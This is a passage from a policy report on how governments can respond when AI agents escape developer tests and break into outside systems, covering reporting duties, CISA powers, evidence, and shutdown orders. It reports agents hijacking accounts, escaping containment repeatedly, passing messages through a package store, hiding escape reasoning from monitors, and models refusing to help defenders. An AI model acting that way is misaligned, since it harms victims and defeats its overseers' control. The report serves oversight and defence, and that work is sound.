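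Lawmakers can reduce this risk without excusing the underlying conduct. CIRCIA generally keeps a required report out of evidence in court, though a claimant can still prove the same facts with other evidence. American aviation regulators waive penalties for many accidental violations that pilots promptly report to a confidential system. GovAI recommends testing similar protection for early AI reports, along with mandatory reporting of near-misses and independent investigation of the most serious cases. Protection is easier to justify for near-misses because they usually have no victim who would lose evidence.

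#### Leaks

Reports may describe unfixed flaws, and a central collection of reports would attract spies. The suspected intrusions at several US agencies make this a realistic concern. But an early notice can name the affected system and the time of entry without explaining how the agent got in. The developer can send the technical details to the system's owner and the software's maker, then share them more widely once the flaw is fixed.

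These objections are mostly about how to design a reporting duty, and they are weak when an agent has entered a stranger's system. Such cases are easier to define than near-misses, and the owner needs to know about them whatever the company's legal position.

### Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. According to CNAS, the bill would require disclosure of significant AI risks and incidents. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

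The next Congress may be more receptive to mandatory incident reporting. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both parties might support requiring reports to Congress. Trump opposes binding AI rules, so supporters may need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override his veto.

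## What security agencies can do

A security agency can usually start helping a victim within hours of learning that an AI agent is inside the victim's system. Stopping the agent is harder, because it normally runs on its developer's computers and few governments can order a developer to switch a model off. Agencies could use other legal powers, but many of these require a suspected crime, and an accidental intrusion may not be one.

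### Warning and helping victims

In the United States, the Homeland Security Act lets CISA give technical help to organisations that ask for it, while the FBI investigates the intrusion. Neither agency needs to know who is responsible before starting. They can help the victim find whatever the AI system left behind and warn other organisations that use the same software. Since 2021, CISA has also been able to subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable industrial systems so that it can contact them. It cannot make a private company accept its help or follow its advice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the Australian Signals Directorate offer similar help, and EU law requires every member state to have a response team.

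An agency can warn only the victims it knows about, and the developer's logs may hold the only complete record of them. Agents are also hard to shut out. Participants in a May NIST workshop said that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, MeriTalk reports.

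#### When AI models refuse to help defenders

After American commercial models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, its staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese "open-weight" model, meaning one that can be downloaded. Using it also let them keep the attack logs, and any credentials in them, on their own machines.

The training organisation SANS has since published a self-assessment for security teams based on the incident. Its questions include whether a team could switch to a model it controls "without a procurement cycle" if its model provider would not accept its data, and whether the team's response plan covers a breach that began with a supplier's internal test.

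Preparing a model in advance is sensible for a large company, but a small hospital is unlikely to have the hardware or the staff, so a national agency could run a model on its behalf. Developers could also check the identity of incident responders in advance and relax the filters for them. That would give more defenders access to the strongest models, although a stolen responder's account would be very useful to an attacker. A team that relies on verified access should therefore keep an open-weight model in reserve, on an isolated machine in case somebody has tampered with the model.

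### Emergency directives to federal agencies

CISA has much more power over the government's own computers. Under 44 U.S.C. § 3553(h), the secretary of homeland security can order civilian federal agencies to take any lawful action on their systems in response to a substantial security threat. In practice, CISA issues these emergency directives. In December 2020, after Russian spies tampered with the network management software SolarWinds Orion, CISA told agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately.

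A CISA directive could require federal agencies to cancel exposed credentials or take a vulnerable portal offline while an AI agent was still active. It could also require an agency to shut down an AI agent it operates if that agent had accessed systems it wasn't meant to. But CISA's directives do not bind private companies or state governments, and they do not cover military or intelligence systems. The NSA can issue separate directives for national security systems.

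### Preserving evidence

Investigators need records from both sides of an intrusion, and logs can disappear within weeks. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2703(f), an American agency can require a communications or cloud provider to keep existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. This power works well for a hijacked cloud account. It is less clear that it covers a developer's internal test records, because the law mainly concerns services provided to customers. Prosecutors would normally obtain those records with a grand jury subpoena or a search warrant. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime even if no preservation request covers them.

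The model's weights are evidence too. A model in training changes with every update, so unless the developer saves a copy, the version that carried out the intrusion may no longer exist. With a saved copy, investigators can rerun the same situation many times and measure how often the model attacks. They need many runs because the same model can act differently under similar conditions.

A model's weights are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and a foreign intelligence service would want to steal them from an evidence store. An agency could leave a sealed copy with the developer and keep only a cryptographic hash, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Logs create a similar problem because they may contain private data. Participants in the NIST workshop noted the tension between preserving such records and protecting their contents.

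### Removing code from private machines

An agent may leave code on computers without their owners' knowledge. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one US judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more federal court districts. Before then, investigators had to go to a judge in each district.

The FBI carried out a court-authorised operation of this kind in December 2023 against the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked devices that Chinese state hackers used to hide the source of their attacks. The botnet consisted of hundreds of American home and small-office routers, most of them too old to receive security updates. The FBI tested its method on the same types of router, then remotely deleted the malware from the infected ones and blocked their contact with the devices that controlled them. Restarting a router undid the FBI's changes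 and left it open to reinfection.

A similar operation could remove code, such as a malicious package, that an AI agent had left in identical form on many machines. It would work less well if the agent had written different code for each victim. Deleting the code also would not revoke any credentials the agent had copied.

The legal basis for a warrant is also weaker when the intrusion was an accident. The multi-district rule applies to investigations of the CFAA's damage offences, all of which require that someone intended either the damage or the access. A judge could reasonably approve a warrant while the intruder was unknown, but the case for it would weaken once a developer had shown that the intrusion came from a test that went wrong. Investigators would then have to ask each computer's owner for permission. Most owners would probably agree, but finding them all would take time.

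### Getting the agent stopped

#### Through the developer

Security agencies can stop an agent most quickly by asking its developer, whose staff can end the process that runs it. A developer that has just learned of an intrusion has good reason to agree. But it may dispute that the agent is its own, or want to stop only that agent and leave thousands of similar ones running.

No US statute gives a security agency a general power to order a private developer to halt a model. The FBI could seize the computers involved if a judge found probable cause of a crime, but this would be a crude way to stop an agent spread across a large data centre. A regulator could ask a court for an injunction, but would need to show a likely breach of an existing law. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, but applying it to a failed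 test would be a considerable stretch.

The executive branch has indirect leverage. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has said the government could use export controls and other tools against developers that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Export controls could cut a developer off from its foreign customers, but they would not stop an agent running on American servers. The government also has leverage as a large customer. A Senate bill would require big AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

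#### Through cloud and network providers

Agents that leave a test environment usually need other companies' services. A cloud provider can suspend a hijacked account under its own terms, often quickly, and the agency does not have to identify the developer first. Package registries can similarly remove packages they host. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour.

An agent that loses access to one account may switch to another. OpenAI's agents used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, so cutting off one account might only have slowed the attack. Blocking a whole service would be more effective but would shut out its legitimate users. A provider that hosts an agent's model can be much more certain of stopping the agent, because the agent cannot act without the computers that run its model.

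#### Through foreign governments

If the servers are abroad, an agency can use the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty whose members include the United States, Britain, Australia and most EU countries, but not China or Russia. Each member runs a 24-hour contact point and can ask another member to preserve data for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request. The treaty is about criminal evidence, so a government that was sure the access was accidental might struggle to use it.

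With China, Washington would have to rely on ordinary diplomacy or the new incident channel. Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, but according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, China divides responsibility for AI among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical capacity. Many of the country's best specialists work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. A Chinese official might therefore be able to order a developer to stop an agent but be unable to check whether the developer had complied. If a government refuses to help, breaking into servers on its territory raises the legal problems of countermeasures and necessity.

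### Powers in four jurisdictions

The table leaves out the ordinary police powers to search for and seize evidence, which exist in all four.

| | Orders to organisations under attack | Power to restrict a model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | CISA can direct civilian federal agencies, and some regulators can direct companies in their sectors | No general power, so the government would need a court injunction |
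| United Kingdom | Regulators can enforce security duties on essential services | No power specific to AI models |
| Australia | The government can direct operators of critical infrastructure, and the ASD can step in as a last resort | None in force that applies to developers generally |
| European Union | National authorities can give binding instructions to important organisations, including large cloud providers | The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

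Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' agreement and cannot give developers orders. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, however, ministers can require a telecommunications operator in the UK to take steps for national security if an independent judicial commissioner approves. The Act's definition of an operator is broad and might include some cloud companies, although its drafters did not have AI agents that gain unintended access in mind.

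Australia has the strongest emergency power over victims. If a cyber incident seriously threatens the country's stability, defence or national security, the home affairs minister can authorise orders requiring the operator of a critical asset to provide information or take specific action. If the operator is unwilling or unable to act, the ASD can enter and alter its systems, provided the prime minister and the defence minister agree. The Medicare intrusion was far below this threshold. Even in a severe case, these orders would apply to Australian infrastructure and not to a developer in California.

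The EU comes closest to having the power to shut a model down. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider and evaluate the model, including through its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the provider to reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

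The European Commission's powers to restrict or withdraw a model are poorly suited to an intrusion in progress. The Commission will normally gather evidence and talk to the provider before restricting anything, which could take months. Withdrawing a model from the European market also does not stop its developer from testing it internally elsewhere, and such tests caused most of the year's intrusions. Reporting an incident to the EU does not guarantee a thorough inquiry either. GovAI points out that OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident, but that the rules do not require an independent investigation.

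### A worked timeline

Suppose an AI agent run by an American developer has hijacked a cloud account and used it to enter the servers of a company that supplies software to water utilities. It has also found a login for a federal agency. The times below are invented and fairly optimistic.

| Time | Step | Does it depend on the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The software company notices an intruder and disconnects the affected server | No |
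| Hour 2 | It calls the FBI and CISA | No |
| Hour 4 | The cloud provider preserves its records and suspends the hijacked account | No |
| Hour 10 | CISA warns the utilities and orders federal agencies to cancel exposed logins | Partly, because only the developer may know every login the agent took |
| Hour 16 | The agent returns through a second cloud service, and the provider blocks it again | No, but only the developer can stop it for good |
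| Day 2 | Investigators suspect an AI test and ask the main developers to search their records | Yes |
| Day 3 | One developer finds a match, stops the agent and pauses similar ones | Yes |
| Day 4 | It hands over logs and a list of the systems the agent reached | Yes, unless the FBI gets a warrant |
| Day 8 | Owners or investigators remove leftover code | Partly, because the logs show where to look |

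The agencies can do a lot in the first ten hours without knowing whose agent it is. After that, they depend increasingly on the developer. If the developer denied responsibility on day 3, the FBI would need enough evidence to persuade a judge that a crime had occurred and that the developer's computers held proof of it. Meanwhile, the cloud providers and the victims would have to block the agent each time it came back.

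The part of the response that depended on the developer took longer in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI did not begin to stop its agents until six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. If an agent had copied its model's weights to outside servers, agencies would also have to work with hosting companies and foreign governments to find each copy.

A 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues), argued for emergency protocols a year before the Hugging Face intrusion. A protocol that named a contact at every large developer, available at any hour, could shorten this timeline by a day or more without any new legal power.

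### What the agencies ask of operators

Better preparation by operators would make many of these powers unnecessary. Practices 1 to 7 in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) cover what an operator should do before, during and after a control incident.

| Practice | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access their task needs, route any internet access through a monitored gateway, and build a fast way to stop them |
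| 2. Readiness | Rehearse incidents, bring in outside auditors, and start a run only when senior leaders accept the risk |
| 3. Monitoring | Define what each agent may do, and watch the model, its supporting software, the machine and the network |
| 4. Secure monitors | Test the monitors by attacking them, and keep agents away from monitoring systems and logs |
| 5. Evidence | Save weights and tamper-resistant logs, including reasoning and blocked actions |
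| 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, cancel credentials and close hidden ways back in |
| 7. Restart | Rebuild from verified copies, check that every control works, and record the remaining risk |

Several of these practices address mistakes from the summer. The agencies recommend that operators use infrastructure once and then discard it. If each run had had its own package store, OpenAI's agents could hardly have used it to exchange messages. The agencies also ask operators to assume, when designing controls, that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" flaws. To detect an escape, operators can plant canaries, items outside an agent's permitted area that set off an alert if the agent touches them.

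Under Practice 7, the operator should check that its strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions, as National Law Review explains. This check is useful but might not have been enough in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped again through a different flaw. The strict limits on network access in Practice 1 would have protected better.

Practice 7 also covers a problem that ordinary computer security does not have. If developers penalise a model during training whenever its chain of thought mentions an escape, the model may learn to leave the escape out of its reasoning. The agencies therefore ask for "training-safe recovery", meaning repairs that neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect. The concern is realistic, as Christiano (2026) says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that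 models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating.

#### How much can voluntary guidance achieve?

The seven practices are voluntary, and operators face no penalty for ignoring them. NSA (2026) says the agencies "strongly encourage" every organisation that uses AI to adopt them. Encouragement may be enough for companies that have just had an embarrassing incident, but it does little to stop a small testing firm that is short of money from skipping the practices.

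The practices are also hard to carry out at scale. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models in tests because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The agencies want people to verify the key facts of an incident and models from a different family to cross-check them. Even the independent investigators of the Hugging Face case relied on one of the models involved to read most of the records.

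Johnson also reports criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic for using a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when established incident-response firms are available. A serious investigation needs both the established firms, which probably know more about tracing stolen credentials and securing networks, and the research groups, which know more about reading chains of thought.

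TechRadar's opinion piece on victims identifies a gap in Practice 3, which omits identity systems from the layers that operators should monitor. These systems record the logins and tokens that an agent uses. The article's author works for a security company, but his point is a good one because agents used stolen credentials to enter several of their victims' systems. He also advises victims to rely on logs from their own systems and to check an agent's account of its actions.

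### What the US government did in 2026

#### Inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). It later sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The subpoenas came a day after eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law.

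The FTC's likely legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* suggests that a developer might act unfairly by failing to contain an agent that could foreseeably cause harm, or deceptively by exaggerating its safeguards. The FTC could seek an injunction or a settlement requiring regular audits. It would probably have a stronger case over public claims about safety than over the Hugging Face intrusion itself, because the research model was not a consumer product. No charges or settlement were publicly known by early December.

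Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September, Axios reported. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses and expose facts a company would prefer to keep private, but they cannot order a company to stop a test. No findings from Hawley's inquiry were public by early December.

#### The White House accord

In late September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, signed an accord that he called "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and want the committee to meet by January 31, 2027.

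Outside auditors could help if they can see internal incidents and publish what they find. But the accord does not require companies to notify a regulator and sets no deadlines for reports, according to Delo. The accord has no legal force, and it is too early to know whether the companies will keep their promises.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Michael, the FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff and coordinates federal policy, but it is not a conventional regulator, as Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* explains.

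The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force agreed to commission the president's science advisers to study AI risks and did not discuss new laws or rules. That week its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification or "inadequate corrective action". The task force's first case was the Anthropic test model that had sent visa applications to the State Department.

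By November the task force had softened its approach. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, it urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that companies would be more willing to report serious ones. Michael was still working with companies on how to report. Some leniency is justified in exchange for candid reports, but a broad liability limit would also protect companies that had been careless. Ferguson attended the meeting, which makes it harder to predict how far his agency will take its investigation.

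The Justice Department announced a separate task force in November. Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This* describes the task force's job as protecting American AI from compromise and from misuse by foreign actors and fraudsters, so it seems aimed at deliberate wrongdoing.

#### The testing centre

The government's main AI testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST. It helped write the October practices, and developers are supposed to send it their voluntary reports. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Delo puts its annual funding at $15 million. Either amount is small for a body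 that may have to judge whether a developer has contained a dangerous model.

Officials have also asked CAISSI to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with its findings, while others hope the closer connection will bring more money.

### Should governments be able to order a shutdown?

A shutdown power could mean that a government can stop one group of agents for a few days, suspend the training of a model for months, or withdraw a model that millions of people use. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, goes further and has called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

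#### Arguments for the power

A developer has commercial reasons to resume work quickly and may misjudge the danger. OpenAI resumed its security tests in early July despite earlier warnings, and an official with the power to delay the tests might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But the official would also have needed to know about the earlier problems, and no official is known to have been aware of them.

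Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the US testing centre and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues in a personal capacity that developers should probably slow down now, until there is enough security, governance and risk management to stop later if necessary. His personal estimate is that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of happening if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though many people would put the figure far lower. His warning that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds also applies to smaller dangers, because an order to shut down a model works best while the model is still confined to computers that its developer controls.

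#### Arguments against it

Trump argues that slowing down could give Chinese companies an advantage and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Clayton similarly told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Stopping a single test for three days would hardly affect competition with China, though competition is a serious objection to a long pause by only one country. Law enforcement is a poor answer to accidents, because there may be nobody to prosecute.

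An official could also shut down more than necessary. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that cannot tell how far an AI incident has spread may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. An agency that withdrew a widely used model could interrupt work at hospitals and businesses unconnected to the incident, and deprive security teams of a tool they needed.

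Political abuse is a greater danger. A president who could halt a developer's work at will could use the threat to punish critics or favour friends. Michael's remarks about export controls suggest that officials are already willing to use whatever powers they have as leverage. Evidence for a shutdown order would also be unconvincing if it came from a testing centre that answers informally to the White House.

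#### A narrower power

American mine safety law allows a more limited shutdown order. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can order people out of the affected part of a mine at once, and the company can challenge the order afterwards. A similar law for AI could let a technical agency stop specific agents for up to 72 hours if it had evidence that they had entered an outside system. A judge would have to approve a longer stoppage. Such an order would have disrupted OpenAI little in July, and the time limit and the judge would make it harder to misuse. It would not stop agents abroad or copies of a model that had already left the developer's computers.

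The year's intrusions are a much stronger argument for this narrow power than for a general halt to training. Developers lost control of their agents, but the damage was modest, so the case for a long pause depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Congress may be open to some version of the idea. Wiblin sees tentative signs that large majorities could support "kill switches", though the term could mean anything from an emergency stop for one test to power over the whole industry.
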